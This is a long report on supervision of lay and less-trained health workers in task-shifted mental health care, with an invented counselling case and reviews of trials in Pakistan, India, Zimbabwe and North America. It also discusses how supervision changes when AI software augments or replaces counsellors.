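# Human Supervision in Delegated Health Care, and What Happens to It When AI Takes Over the Work

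## Task-shifting and the supervision built into it

Task-shifting is the transfer of clinical tasks from more highly trained health workers to workers with less training. For example, a nurse may prescribe in place of a doctor, a village volunteer may treat malaria, or someone with a few weeks' instruction may counsel people with depression. If the specialist keeps part of the task, such as the diagnosis, it is usually called task-sharing. Some of the workers who take on these tasks, such as nurses, are health professionals. Others are lay health workers, who deliver care after short, task-specific training and have no professional health qualification. Most community health workers, who visit households and staff small outlying posts, are lay health workers.

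Health systems shift tasks mainly because they are short of staff. Training a community health worker takes between one week and one year, depending on the skills the job needs, while training a nurse takes three or four years, according to the briefing *Task shifting to tackle health worker shortages* (2013). In Ethiopia, the briefing's example, nurses spent an estimated 20% of their time on work that community health workers could do: counselling people with HIV, taking their blood and passing the samples to technicians for rapid tests.

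Cost is another reason, since shorter training and lower pay make each hour of care cheaper. The saving is smaller than the difference in wages, because somebody still has to train, visit and correct the new workers. Access is a further reason. In *Supervision of Task-Shared Mental Health Care in Low-Resource Settings*, Kemp, Petersen and colleagues (2019) estimate that 75% of people who need treatment for mental disorders in low- and middle-income countries and other poorly resourced places never get it. No plausible number of new psychiatrists would close that gap soon.

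Richer countries shift tasks too, for somewhat different reasons. In *Task shifting and health system design* (2019), the European Commission's Expert Panel on effective ways of investing in Health argued that the practice could make both the workforce and the budget easier to sustain, improve quality, and let one profession stand in for another in an emergency. The panel found little evidence for the rigid line that many countries draw between doctors' and nurses' work. But it said that nurses and pharmacists in expanded roles need adequate training and support within a team.

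Nearly every serious proposal to shift tasks requires some form of supervision, and in mental health care supervision is part of the definition. Kemp and colleagues define task-sharing as generalists screening, treating or monitoring patients after receiving both training and appropriate supervision from specialists. They consider initial training necessary but insufficient, because a new counsellor learns much of the job by doing it, hearing what went wrong and trying again. A short course can therefore be enough to start on only if someone more skilled stays involved afterwards.

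### What the World Health Organization recommends

The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first global recommendations on task-shifting in 2008, focused mainly on HIV care. According to Kemp and colleagues' summary, the WHO recommended that all workers who take on shifted tasks receive regular supportive supervision, and that their supervisors be competent and know how to supervise.

The WHO (2018) guideline on community health worker programmes gives more detail. It covers paid and unpaid workers in communities who are not professionals and have had some training, "if only for a few hours", but less than two years of it. Its fifteen recommendations deal with the system around these workers, from selection to supplies. Other WHO guidelines cover which treatments they can safely give. In the sixth recommendation, WHO suggests putting effort into the quality of supervision. It also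 suggests that each supervisor have few enough workers to give them regular and meaningful support, and that supervisors be trained, coach and mentor workers, and use direct observation of care, performance data and community feedback.

WHO made this recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Its reviewers found thirteen eligible studies and concluded that supervision generally helped, but the studies seldom compared one way of supervising with another. The panel could therefore endorse supervision but could not say which parts of it were effective. Weak evidence did not by itself rule out a strong recommendation. The evidence for paying community health workers was equally uncertain, yet the same panel voted 18 to 1 to recommend it strongly, largely on grounds of labour rights. Kemp and colleagues are more sceptical about supervision and consider even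 its effect compared with no supervision to be unclear.

### Clinical and administrative supervision

Supervision covers two different jobs, clinical and administrative. CISWH's *A Training Curriculum for Supervisors of Community Health Workers* (2020), from a social work centre at Boston University, teaches them separately and has trainees learn who provides each and how often. Clinical supervision deals with whether the worker understood what was wrong with a patient, did the right thing, and could do it better next time. Administrative supervision deals with attendance, records and supplies. A South African study, *Factors influencing motivation and job satisfaction among supervisors of community health workers*, shows how extensive the administrative work can be. The supervisors' activities included keeping statistics, collating data, writing reports, managing stock, and supplying food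 and materials for distribution.

Both jobs are necessary, since even a well-coached worker cannot test for malaria without test kits. But only clinical supervision can catch clinical mistakes, and it has historically been the weaker of the two. *Supervision of Community Health Workers* (Crigler, Gergen and Perry, 2013) describes an older style in which supervisors came to audit, did mostly administrative work and were often punitive. The ideal then moved, over two decades, toward "supportive" supervision, in which the supervisor coaches, helps to solve problems and offers emotional support to workers who may face violence and severe illness alone.

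In practice, Crigler and colleagues write, supervision in these programmes is virtually nonexistent or of doubtful value most of the time. The supervisor is typically a rural nurse who already has a full-time job, has had no training in supervision and may lack fuel for the motorbike. In one Zambian study, 78% of community health workers reported regular monthly supervision, but 48% said it did them no good. The health-centre staff who made the visits used no standard method or checklist. Anyone who compares an AI service with "supervised" human care should ask whether that supervision took place and what kind it was.

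### The five working parts

The supervision layer, as the term is used here, means the people and procedures that limit, check and correct a care provider's work and take over its hard cases. It has five working parts:

1. Limits on the task fix which patients the worker may treat, what she may do for them and what she must leave alone.
2. A competence test before starting establishes that she can do the task to a set standard before she sees patients on her own.
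3. Case review is a supervisor's examination of her actual cases, by discussion, observation, recording or record check.
4. Escalation is the passing of a case to someone with more skill or authority because it exceeds her limits.
5. A named person or body answers for the care, which means having to explain what went wrong and having the power to change the service.

This report uses its own five-part division for analysis. Real programmes combine the parts, and the WHO guideline covers them in different places. In the guideline, written agreements for paid workers specify their role and responsibilities, formal certification follows a demonstration of competence, observation of care is part of supervision, and referral is one of the core skills in the training curriculum. The five parts exclude purely administrative supervision, except where a missing form or an empty medicine box affects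 a patient's care.

The last of the five is the easiest for programmes to leave vague. The World Health Professions Alliance (WHPA) asks for a clear statement of who is responsible for the supportive supervision of assistive staff. Pakistan's Lady Health Worker Programme, as Crigler and colleagues describe it, has a chain of supervision. Each worker belongs to a particular clinic and has a supervisor who should visit her village every month, and a district coordinator supervises the supervisors. This chain makes it possible to find out who should have known about a problem, but it doesn't settle whether anyone in it is legally liable.

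### One case, followed through

The following case is invented, but the treatment in it resembles Problem Management Plus, a real five-session psychological intervention that trained helpers deliver to adults in distress. WHO's training manual, *Problem Management Plus (PM+) psychological intervention for individuals*, sets out requirements for supervision and competency-based assessments along with the content of the training.

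Suppose a clinic employs a lay counsellor to give a five-session course of this sort. Her written limits allow her to see adults with mild or moderate depression and teach them the techniques in the manual. She may not diagnose, advise on medicines, or continue alone with anyone who might be at risk of suicide. Before seeing her first client, she had to pass a competence test. A trainer played a distressed client who hinted at not wanting to live, and an assessor noted whether the counsellor asked about it directly.

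In the third session, a client who has slept badly since losing her job says her children would be better off without her. People sometimes say this without meaning it, so the counsellor asks, as she did in the test, whether the client has been thinking of ending her life. The client says she has, most nights this week. The case is now outside the counsellor's limits, so she escalates it by staying in the room, phoning the clinic's mental health nurse and handing the client over in person. The nurse assesses the danger, agrees a safety plan with the client and gets her an urgent appointment with a psychiatrist.

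The counsellor could easily have put the remark down to tiredness and made a note to bring it up next week. That would have been under-triage, which means judging a case less urgent than it is. Escalation does not protect against this error, because a worker can only pass on a danger she has noticed.

Case review can pick up what the counsellor missed. On Friday a psychologist who supervises six counsellors listens to recordings of this client's sessions. He hears that the client had said something similar in the second session and that the counsellor went straight on to the next exercise. He also checks fidelity, meaning how closely a provider follows the treatment as designed and tested, and finds that the counsellor has been choosing the problem to work on when the client should choose it. He and the counsellor go over both points and rehearse them. The review improves the counsellor's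 next fifty sessions, but it comes three days late for a client in danger on Tuesday.

Services check decisions at different times. Sign-off is a clinician's approval of a decision before it reaches the patient; this clinic might require it before a counsellor discharges anyone. Sampled review means checking only a fraction of decisions, usually after they have taken effect, and is all the psychologist can manage for most of his six counsellors' recordings. Sign-off can stop a particular mistake but takes a clinician's time on every case. Sampled review takes far less time and is better suited to finding counsellors' habits than to protecting individual patients.

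Finally, the clinic's medical director is responsible for the counselling service. If the client's family asks why nobody acted after the second session, the director must answer, and can retrain the counsellor, tighten the limits, hire a second psychologist or close the service. The counsellor and the psychologist have their own duties, but neither has the authority to make all these changes.

### Augmentation and substitution

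The idea of passing clinical work to machines is older than current AI systems. In 2019, the Expert Panel on effective ways of investing in Health listed technology among the options to which tasks could be shifted, alongside patients, their carers and other health workers. The panel also had a category called "substitution/delegation". In this report, "substitution" has a narrower meaning and is contrasted with augmentation.

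Augmentation means adding software to a service while keeping its staff and supervisors. In the clinic, a program might transcribe each session and highlight sentences that suggest a risk of suicide. All five parts of the supervision layer remain, but the people in them may behave differently because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence or one's own judgement should lead one to reject it. If the program doesn't highlight the remark about the children, a counsellor who would once have asked about it may let it pass, and the psychologist may skip that recording on Friday.

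Substitution means using software in place of the staff who did the work, the staff who checked it, or both. What remains of the supervision layer then depends on whose job has gone:

| Part | Software replaces the counsellor | Software replaces the psychologist | Software replaces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the task | The clinic must rebuild them in the software | Stand | The clinic must rebuild them in the software |
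| Competence test | The counsellor's pass no longer counts; the software needs its own test | Stands for the counsellor; the reviewing software needs a test | Both programs need a test |
| Case review | Stands, if the psychologist can keep up with the volume | Becomes automatic scoring | Becomes one program's scoring of another |
| Escalation | The nurse is still there, but nobody is in the room with the client | Stands, as long as the nurse's post does | Depends on whether the clinic keeps a nurse to receive cases |
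| Someone who answers for the care | The director, if the clinic runs the software | The director | The director, if the clinic runs the software |

Suppose the client types the same sentence to a chatbot at two in the morning. The software may recognise the danger and ask the right question, but it cannot sit with her, and the nurse is asleep. The clinic can create a night on-call post, but it may not want to if it bought the software to save on salaries. Review also becomes harder. Six counsellors hold perhaps a hundred sessions a week, while a chatbot can hold that many conversations in an evening, so a psychologist with the same hours will review a much smaller share.

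The table also applies only if there is a clinic. If the client downloaded the program from a company unconnected to her health service, there may be no psychologist, nurse or director involved. Any supervision is then whatever the company has chosen to build.

Substitution can also be partial. Step-by-Step, a digital self-help programme for adults with depression, does much of what a counsellor would do in a course of sessions. According to WHO, users in randomised trials of the programme also had brief support over five weeks from a trained, supervised non-specialist helper. Users of such a programme have a person to talk to, and if they say something worrying, that person can call a supervisor.

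## Trials of care by less-trained health workers

In most of the best-known trials of task-shifting, patients treated by less-trained workers did at least as well as the comparison group, and often much better. The workers in those trials had supervisors. It is hard to say how much of the benefit came from supervision, because none of the trials described here compared supervised workers with unsupervised workers giving the same treatment.

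Many of the trials are cluster-randomised, which means that researchers randomly assigned whole clinics or districts, rather than individual patients. This keeps workers trained in the new treatment from also seeing patients in the comparison group. The comparison group usually received "enhanced usual care", meaning the ordinary service plus some addition, such as telling the doctor which patients had screened positive for depression. The addition is often ethically required, but it leaves these patients better off than they would be with the ordinary service, so it tends to reduce the measured benefit of the new treatment.

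### Depressed mothers in Pakistan

The Thinking Healthy Programme uses techniques from cognitive behaviour therapy in home visits to depressed mothers. *Cognitive behaviour therapy-based intervention by community health workers for mothers with depression* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2008) tested it in two rural areas near Rawalpindi. Pakistan then had about 350 psychiatrists for more than 130 million people, and no specialist mental health services in the countryside. The researchers randomised 40 local districts and enrolled 903 women with major depression who were in the last three months of pregnancy.

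In half the districts, 40 Lady Health Workers learned the treatment in two days, with a one-day refresher four months later. Lady Health Workers are village women with secondary schooling who usually provide preventive care for mothers and children. They followed a step-by-step manual and visited each mother sixteen times, from the last month of pregnancy to about ten months after the birth. In the other districts, Lady Health Workers without the extra training made the same number of visits.

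Six months after the birth, 23% of the women in the treatment group had major depression, against 53% in the comparison group. At twelve months the figures were 27% and 59%. The psychiatrists who made the diagnoses did not know which group a woman was in. Depression was a secondary outcome. Rahman and colleagues chose the babies' weight and height as the primary outcomes, and neither differed significantly between the groups, though the treated mothers' babies had less diarrhoea and were more likely to be fully immunised.

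The trained workers met once a month for half a day of group supervision, led by experienced members of the research team. The comparison workers also had monthly supervision, and the researchers monitored both groups to make sure they made their visits. Because both groups had some oversight, the trial tested the effect of training in the therapy but not the effect of the oversight itself.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that regular, monitored visits may have been therapeutic by themselves. In the comparison group, 47% of women had recovered at six months, while an earlier study in the same area had found that only 24% recovered without treatment. Their suggestion is plausible, but the two figures come from different studies, and the mothers may have benefited from the company whether or not anyone was checking on their visitors.

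Later versions of the programme had mixed results. In the 2008 trial, none of the forty trained workers considered the therapy an extra burden. But according to the review *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises*, Lady Health Workers often turned out to be overburdened with other duties, so researchers began training local mothers as volunteers instead. Another review, *Improving mental ill-health with psycho-social group interventions in South Asia*, describes a 2019 trial in which this peer-delivered version reduced disability but had no effect on symptoms of depression or on remission. The review puts the strength of implementation in the peer programme at 77% to 96% and reports no association between it and depression scores, so supervisors can't assume that faithful delivery will benefit patients.

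A newer version gives the peers digital support. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* reports a trial of it among 980 women in 70 village clusters near Rawalpindi. This was a non-inferiority trial, so the researchers decided in advance that the new version would count as good enough if its remission rate was no more than 10 percentage points below the standard programme's. At three months, its rate was almost 9 points higher.

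### Lay counsellors in Goa

The MANAS trial, in the Indian state of Goa, tested team care for common mental disorders, the usual name for depression and anxiety of the kinds seen in primary care. A lay counsellor managed each patient's care and provided the talking treatments, the clinic's doctor prescribed antidepressants, and a psychiatrist visited about once a month and took phone calls between visits. The counsellors came from outside health care and had two months' training. Patel, Weiss and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness of an intervention led by lay health counsellors*, randomised 24 primary care facilities, half public and half private, and enrolled 2,796 adults who had screened positive for these disorders.

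Care increased in steps. Every patient got an explanation of their symptoms and simple advice, such as breathing exercises. Patients who were more severely ill or did not improve were offered antidepressants, a course of interpersonal psychotherapy with the counsellor, or both. The psychiatrist saw patients for whom these treatments had failed, who were at high risk of suicide, who were also dependent on alcohol, or whose diagnosis was unclear. The doctor could also ask the psychiatrist for a consultation.

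After six months, 65.0% of patients with a confirmed disorder had recovered in clinics with the counsellor, against 52.9% in clinics with enhanced usual care. The difference came entirely from the public clinics, where recovery was 65.9% with the counsellor and 42.5% without. In private clinics it was 64.1% with the counsellor and 65.9% without. *Lay health worker led intervention for depressive and anxiety disorders in India* (Patel, Weiss and colleagues, 2011) found the same pattern a year after enrolment. Over the year, common mental disorders were 30% less prevalent in public clinics with the counsellor than in those without, and suicide plans or attempts were 36% less common.

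The private clinics may have been unusual. The researchers wrote to more than 400 private practitioners and got a poor response, so those who took part were probably more interested in mental health than most. Private doctors may also give enough personal attention that a counsellor adds little. Pereira, Andrew and colleagues (2011), in *The integration of the treatment for common mental disorders in primary care*, interviewed 119 members of the clinics' teams after the trial, and early findings supported this explanation. Under either explanation, ordinary care in the private clinics was already good, so a supervised counsellor added almost nothing there, though one helped a great deal where care was poor.

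Some of the same researchers later tried a more demanding treatment with more demanding supervision. *The Healthy Activity Program (HAP), a lay counsellor-delivered brief psychological treatment* (Patel, Weobong and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of 495 adults with moderately severe to severe depression, recruited at ten public health centres in Goa. Lay counsellors delivered behavioural activation, which helps people plan and resume rewarding activities, in six to eight sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. The researchers randomised individual patients, and the doctors did not know who was seeing a counsellor.

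The trainee counsellors attended a three-week workshop and then treated patients for six months as interns. Only the eleven who met a set standard in role-plays and on ratings of their therapy went on to the trial. During the trial, they met every week in groups of four to six to discuss their work and rate a randomly chosen tenth of the recorded sessions. They also had individual supervision twice a month. An international expert trained and supervised five local specialists, who trained and supervised the counsellors. Patients who did not respond could be referred to a specialist.

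After three months, 64% of the counselled patients were in remission, against 39% of those who received enhanced usual care. On the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire on which higher scores mean worse depression, the counselled patients averaged 20.0, against 27.5 for the others. Suicidal thoughts or attempts were about 40% less common among the counselled patients. *Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme* (Weobong, Weiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that the programme was still effective at twelve months and was cost-effective.

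### The Friendship Bench in Zimbabwe

The lay workers on the Friendship Bench in Harare were women the city employed as health promoters, with an average age of 58 and eight years of schooling. They taught problem-solving therapy on a bench outside the clinic. Over about six sessions, a client listed her problems, chose one, and made a plan she could carry out before the next meeting. In an earlier pilot without a comparison group, the average symptom score of 320 patients fell from 11.3 to 6.5 out of 14.

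*The Friendship Bench programme* (Chibanda, Bowers and colleagues, 2015) sets out the plan for a proper trial in 24 clinics, with 24 participants in each. A psychologist or a senior member of the team would supervise the workers in a group every week. Every session was to be recorded, and psychologists and psychiatrists on the research team would check the recordings against a list of the therapy's essential parts. A worker who got stuck during a session could turn to a supervisor at the clinic or phone someone on the team.

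The rules for hard cases used a questionnaire score as well as the worker's judgement. Anyone in the intervention group who scored 20 or more out of 27 on a depression questionnaire was to go straight to a clinical psychologist. These patients stayed in the trial, kept seeing the lay worker and received extra care from the psychologist or a psychiatrist. In the comparison clinics, staff referred patients to a psychiatric facility when they could not manage the case themselves.

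*Effect of a Primary Care-Based Psychological Intervention* (Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) reported that the intervention group had fewer symptoms after six months than the group receiving enhanced usual care. This is good evidence for the service as a whole, but weaker evidence about what a lay worker can do, because some of the most severely ill patients also had a specialist.

### Non-specialists against specialists in North America

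The trials in Pakistan, India and Zimbabwe mostly compared lay care with a service that offered little psychological treatment. Deciding whether to replace a specialist requires a direct comparison between specialists and non-specialists, which the SUMMIT trial, published by Singla and colleagues in 2025, provides. The trial enrolled 1,230 pregnant and postpartum women around Chapel Hill, Chicago and Toronto, according to *Engagement, efficacy, and experiences of psychotherapy for perinatal populations*. All were offered a short course of behavioural activation. Researchers randomly assigned each woman to a specialist or a non-specialist, and to sessions in person or by video.

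The specialists were psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers with at least five years' experience of therapy. The trial's protocol, *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)*, describes the non-specialists as nurses and midwives with no formal training in mental health care. After three months, the non-specialists' patients did no worse on symptoms of depression and anxiety than the specialists' patients, within the margin set beforehand. Video sessions were also non-inferior to sessions in person. *Bridges to treatment satisfaction*, a later analysis of the same trial, reports high satisfaction and low dropout.

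The two groups of providers worked under different conditions. The protocol gave the nurses and midwives a supervisor, an expert in behavioural activation, while they were treating patients, but it mentions no such supervisor for the specialists. The trial therefore supports replacing a specialist with a nurse supervised by an expert. It does not show what would happen if a hospital hired the nurse without paying for the expert. According to *Barriers and Facilitators to Resuming In-Person Psychotherapy with Perinatal Patients*, the trial also excluded women with active suicidal intent, psychosis, mania or active substance abuse, so its result does not cover the patients for whom a specialist's judgement matters most.

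### Nurses treating HIV and village workers treating newborns

Task-shifting has also been tried in care where mistakes can kill quickly. In South Africa, the CIPRA-SA trial (Sanne and colleagues, 2010) found that nurses were non-inferior to doctors at monitoring people on HIV drugs. In the STRETCH trial (Fairall and colleagues, 2012), primary-care nurses started and renewed the prescriptions themselves. Deaths did not differ significantly between their clinics and those where doctors still prescribed. However, nurses have years of professional training, so these results are weak evidence about workers with only a few weeks of it.

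The Gadchiroli trial in rural India, which Bang and colleagues published in 1999, is a closer parallel to lay counselling. They trained village women to visit newborns at home and treat suspected sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with antibiotics, including injections. Newborn deaths fell well below those in comparison villages. The researchers did not assign villages at random, and the programme also included health education and general newborn care, so the contribution of any one element is uncertain.

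The table sets out the main mental health trials.

| Trial | Worker | Training | Supervision and hard cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Healthy, Pakistan | Lady Health Workers | 2 days, then a 1-day refresher | Monthly half-day groups led by researchers; the comparison workers also had monthly supervision | Major depression at 6 months: 23% against 53% |
| MANAS, Goa | Lay counsellors | 2 months | Psychiatrist visited about monthly, advised by phone and saw high-risk patients | Recovery at 6 months: 65.9% against 42.5% in public clinics, 64.1% against 65.9% in private ones |
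| Friendship Bench, Zimbabwe | City health promoters | Training in problem-solving therapy | Weekly groups led by a psychologist or senior team member; very high scorers went to a psychologist | Fewer symptoms at 6 months than with enhanced usual care |
| Healthy Activity Program, Goa | Lay counsellors | 3-week workshop, 6-month internship and competence test | Weekly peer groups that rated recordings; individual supervision twice a month; specialist referral | Remission at 3 months: 64% against 39% |
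| SUMMIT, North America | Nurses and midwives new to mental health care | Training in behavioural activation | An expert in the treatment supervised them | Non-inferior to specialists at 3 months |

### Why the results do not isolate supervision

The trials in the table can't show that supervision made these services work, because each trial changed several things at once. A patient in a MANAS intervention clinic had a new person to talk to, a course of treatment, reminders to take her tablets, and a psychiatrist supervising her care. When Pereira and colleagues asked the clinics' staff what had been critical, the staff named screening, sorting patients by severity, the talking treatments and help with keeping to medication. Staff can be wrong about what helped, but their answers give several possible explanations for the results other than supervision.

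To separate the effects of training and supervision, researchers would have to train all the workers in the same treatment and then randomly assign supervisors to only some of them. Thinking Healthy used nearly the reverse design, in which both groups had supervision but only one was trained in the therapy. It therefore doesn't show whether the manual would have been enough without the monthly meetings.

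Some indirect evidence suggests that supervision matters. *Improving the outcomes of primary care attenders with common mental disorders* (Patel, Kirkwood and colleagues, 2008), the MANAS protocol, cites a systematic review of similar team-based care in richer countries. Services that had specialist supervision or screened every patient tended to get better results, and the professional background of the staff also made a difference. Kemp and colleagues cite research in which programmes without continuing supervision had less competent clinicians and lower fidelity, and they warn that even an established service can decline within two years once support stops.

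These are associations, and a programme that can pay for a psychiatrist's time can probably also pay for better training, smaller caseloads and a reliable supply of medicines. The comparison between MANAS and the Healthy Activity Program has the same weakness. The Healthy Activity Program had closer supervision and a bigger effect than MANAS had overall, but it also had longer training, a different treatment and more severely ill patients.

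So the trials leave open the possibility that some supervision is unnecessary, but that is not a reason to drop it. In Goa, Patel and colleagues tested a counsellor supported by a psychiatrist over the phone, and a health service that removes the psychiatrist is using an arrangement nobody has tested. The same is true of a company that cites these trials as evidence that therapy needs no specialist and then sells a chatbot with no human supervising it.

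### How well the trials measured harm

Showing that supervised care is safe requires evidence about harm as well as benefit, and the Healthy Activity Program trial reported harm comparatively well. Patel and colleagues defined serious adverse events in advance as deaths, suicide attempts and unplanned hospital admissions. Nine patients in the counselling group and ten in the comparison group had such events. This is reassuring, but the numbers are small. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with anything from about 60% fewer serious events in the counselling group to about twice as many.

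MANAS was several times larger but still too small to settle the matter. Patel and colleagues counted three deaths and four suicide attempts in the intervention group, and six of each in the comparison group. None of the deaths was a suicide. As a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened among n people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. The researchers followed up 1,160 intervention patients at six months, so the absence of suicides is consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 390 over that period.

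The MANAS protocol had no rules for stopping the trial early because the team considered none of the treatments experimental or associated with serious outcomes. The team still sent counts of deaths, hospital admissions and suicide attempts to oversight committees at least every three months. If an interviewer learned that a participant in either group had attempted suicide, the team arranged psychiatric care. This was the right thing to do, but it gave the comparison patients support that ordinary patients lack, and may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

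Thinking Healthy has the least evidence on safety. The paper by Rahman and colleagues reports deaths only in its diagram of who left the trial, which counts mothers' deaths together with their illnesses. The diagram lists 27 infant deaths and 15 abortions or stillbirths in the treatment group, and 15 infant deaths and 21 abortions or stillbirths in the comparison group. Total losses were close, at 42 of 463 pregnancies and 36 of 440. The difference in infant deaths could easily be due to chance, and nothing suggests that the therapy caused it. But a trial meant to establish safety would have analysed and discussed those deaths.

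The HIV and newborn trials are stronger on this point because death was among their main outcomes. Suicide is rare in trials of talking therapy, so researchers have to rely on more common warning signs. The evidence on these from the MANAS trial in Goa is encouraging. Over twelve months, 14% of participants reported suicide plans or attempts, so the counsellors were not working only with people at low risk. The intervention made such reports less common in the public clinics.

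Even so, "no more harm than usual care" is a low standard where usual care leaves most depression untreated. None of these trials reports how many patients in danger the lay counsellors missed, so the trials cannot show whether they notice danger as reliably as psychiatrists would.

The trials also took some of that burden off the workers before treatment began. In Pakistan, experienced psychiatrists interviewed every woman before she entered the trial, and women with psychosis were excluded. On the Friendship Bench, a research assistant gave the screening questionnaire, and people with suicidal intent were to be excluded and referred. If an ordinary clinic copies the therapy without this screening, its counsellors will see more dangerous cases than the trial counsellors did.

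### Supervision in trials and in ordinary services

The supervision that produced these results was often better than a health service could afford. The Healthy Activity Program had five local specialists, and an international expert above them, for eleven counsellors. A more recent South African trial, among women with HIV who had experienced sexual trauma, had even more intensive supervision. *A Supervision Framework for Task-Shared Mental Health Workers* (Rabie, Poudyal and colleagues, 2023) describes three psychologists sharing the supervision, in a country with about one psychologist for every 100,000 people. It included a weekly clinical meeting, weekly ratings of the workers' skills, a review of about a tenth of the recordings and a monthly session for emotional support. The workers already had four-year qualifications in nursing or social work.

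Kemp and colleagues found the same problem when they interviewed 16 people who had run or studied such programmes. The lead researcher had often supervised the workers or brought in specialists from a richer country to do it, and this supervision tended to weaken when the grant ended. One academic said that over the long term "things fall apart to a certain degree". A health ministry that adopts a treatment because it worked in a trial may therefore get the treatment and the workers without the supervision the trial provided.

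In a systematic review that Kemp and colleagues cite, only just over half of the trials of task-shared psychological treatment in poorer countries described how supervision was organised or who provided it. In those trials, specialists usually supervised the workers in weekly, in-person groups. The reports of the other trials do not give a service enough detail to copy their supervision.

In *Training and supervision of lay mental health workers in community-based interventions*, Kasujja, Asiimwe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies from East Africa. They found improvements in patients' outcomes and workers' competence, but the training ranged from brief workshops to long apprenticeships, and the supervisors included specialists, peers and people working through digital tools. The review did not pool the effects of these arrangements, so it doesn't show which work best. They describe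 supervision models as inconsistently reported and under-evaluated, much as Kemp and colleagues did seven years earlier.

The cheapest alternative is for workers to supervise one another. Rahman and colleagues recommend this for places that cannot pay trained supervisors. Workers from the same area would meet regularly to discuss the families they visit and share successes and failures. The Healthy Activity Program gives the idea some support, since peers led its weekly groups. But those peers had passed a competence test, used a rating scale and could consult specialists. In Rahman and colleagues' own trial, experienced researchers led the meetings.

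## Limiting the task and testing the provider

Reviewing cases takes up supervisors' time for as long as a service runs. Two other safeguards come mostly before a lay health worker sees her first patient. The programme narrows her task, and then somebody checks that she can do it.

### A narrow task

The lay counsellors in the Healthy Activity Program treated only patients who met set criteria. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of lay counsellor-delivered psychological treatments* (Patel, Weobong and colleagues, 2014) sets out the criteria for that trial and for a sister trial among men with drinking problems. Health assistants did the screening, so the counsellors did not choose their own patients. The assistants looked for people aged 18 to 65 who scored above a cut-off for depression or harmful drinking on a standard questionnaire. They excluded pregnant women and anyone who needed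 emergency treatment or a hospital bed, was drunk at the time, or could not communicate clearly in one of the programme's four languages.

Some of these limits had little to do with safety. The trials excluded people over 65 because people that age had found it particularly hard to engage with the treatment in a pilot study, so the results do not show how older patients would do.

A manual narrowed the work further. To write it, the researchers broke established treatments into separate techniques and kept those that local mental health staff and lay workers rated as acceptable, safe and feasible for lay workers to deliver. The manual limited treatment to eight sessions for depression and four for drinking, so counsellors didn't have to decide themselves how long to continue a treatment that wasn't working.

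Limits like these also make a competence test practical, because an examiner can check a handful of techniques in a morning but not the whole of psychiatry. But the people a programme excludes still need care. Patel and colleagues report that usual care for depression and drinking problems in Goa was in effect no care.

### Role-plays and harmful behaviour

A written exam can show that a trainee knows to ask about suicide, but not whether she will. With the ENACT scale (Enhancing Assessment of Common Therapeutic factors), an assessor watches her counsel an actor and rates basic helping skills such as empathy, confidentiality and assessing the risk of harm. WHO and UNICEF include ENACT in EQUIP (Ensuring Quality in Psychological Support), a free online platform that also has tests for particular treatments.

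*Perspectives on competency-based feedback for training non-specialists to deliver psychological interventions* defines four levels for each skill on EQUIP's scales. Any unhelpful or harmful behaviour puts a skill at level 1, however well the rest of it went. A trainee at level 2 does nothing harmful but lacks some of the basic skills, at level 3 she has all of them, and at level 4 she adds at least one advanced skill. In *Competency-based training and supervision in group problem management plus*, Aram, Silvela and Ventevogel (2026) count breaking confidentiality, making promises and blaming the client as harmful.

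An earlier, more forgiving version of ENACT scored 18 items from 1 to 3, and its developers recommended 80% of the total as the threshold for competence. A trainee who got the lowest mark on risk management and full marks on everything else would have scored 52 out of 54 and passed easily. A Pakistani trial of training for Lady Health Workers, *Using technology to scale-up training and supervision of community health workers*, dropped the items on confidentiality and risk management because they were more clinical. That may have suited the job, but a pass on the other sixteen items is no evidence that a worker would notice a client in danger.

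She may well not notice without training. In *A mixed methods evaluation of a World Health Organization competency-based training package*, Pedersen, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) tested 150 students and health workers in Nepal, Peru and Uganda before and after about 20 hours of training. None had experience of mental health care. Before the course, 98% did something harmful on at least one skill, and 94% did so when assessing the risk of harm. One Peruvian obstetrician had never thought of raising suicide directly with a patient.

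After the course, the share who did something harmful when assessing risk fell to 30%, but only 6% reached level 3 or 4. The remaining 64% did no harm in the role-play but still lacked some of the basic skills. The study had no comparison group, so part of the improvement may have come from taking the same kind of test twice. Skill was still low after the course, however much of the improvement came from the training, and that should worry anyone who plans to send people out after a four-day course.

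Programmes differ in what they do about a low score, and the Goa team was strict. *Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries* (Singla, Weobong and colleagues, 2014) reports that 31 people completed the workshop, then did a set of role-plays and a 150-question exam with a cut-off of 80%. The team chose 20 for the internship, 19 started it, and 12 reached the required standard at the end. In the South African trial with the intensive supervision, Rabie and colleagues required each worker to pass a mock delivery of the whole treatment before she met any patients.

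Other programmes use the test mainly to guide teaching. In an Indian trial, *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of a community intervention in enhancing access to care*, all the trained counsellors went on to treat two people with depression under supervision after their EQUIP assessment. This is defensible if the supervision is close enough to make up for the weaknesses found in the test, but it leaves supervision as the only safeguard, whereas the Goa trials had two.

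### Earning latitude

*Building capacity in mental health interventions in low resource countries* (Murray, Dorsey and colleagues, 2011) describes an apprenticeship model based on starting new counsellors under close supervision. Murray, Dorsey and colleagues drew the model from their work with more than 100 lay counsellors in 12 countries. An outside expert trains local supervisors and counsellors together, with about an hour of coached role-play for every half-hour of lecture. Practice groups start within a week or two. Each counsellor then takes one or two pilot cases. The supervisor reviews each case carefully and may tell the counsellor exactly what to do and say in the next session.

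The supervisor also treats a pilot case, ideally a week or two ahead of the counsellors, to run into the difficulties before they do. When the pilot cases are nearly finished, the supervisor and the trainer decide whether each counsellor can take on more. Murray and colleagues recommend training more people than the programme needs, since some will leave and some will not become competent. Those who struggle can move to other work, such as recruiting clients.

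A counsellor who does well gets more clients and more room for judgement. In Zambia, one counsellor could not shift a religious client's belief that she was worthless. The counsellor's supervisor suggested asking, "What would God say about this thought?" The question was not in the manual, but the supervisor and trainer agreed that it fitted the treatment.

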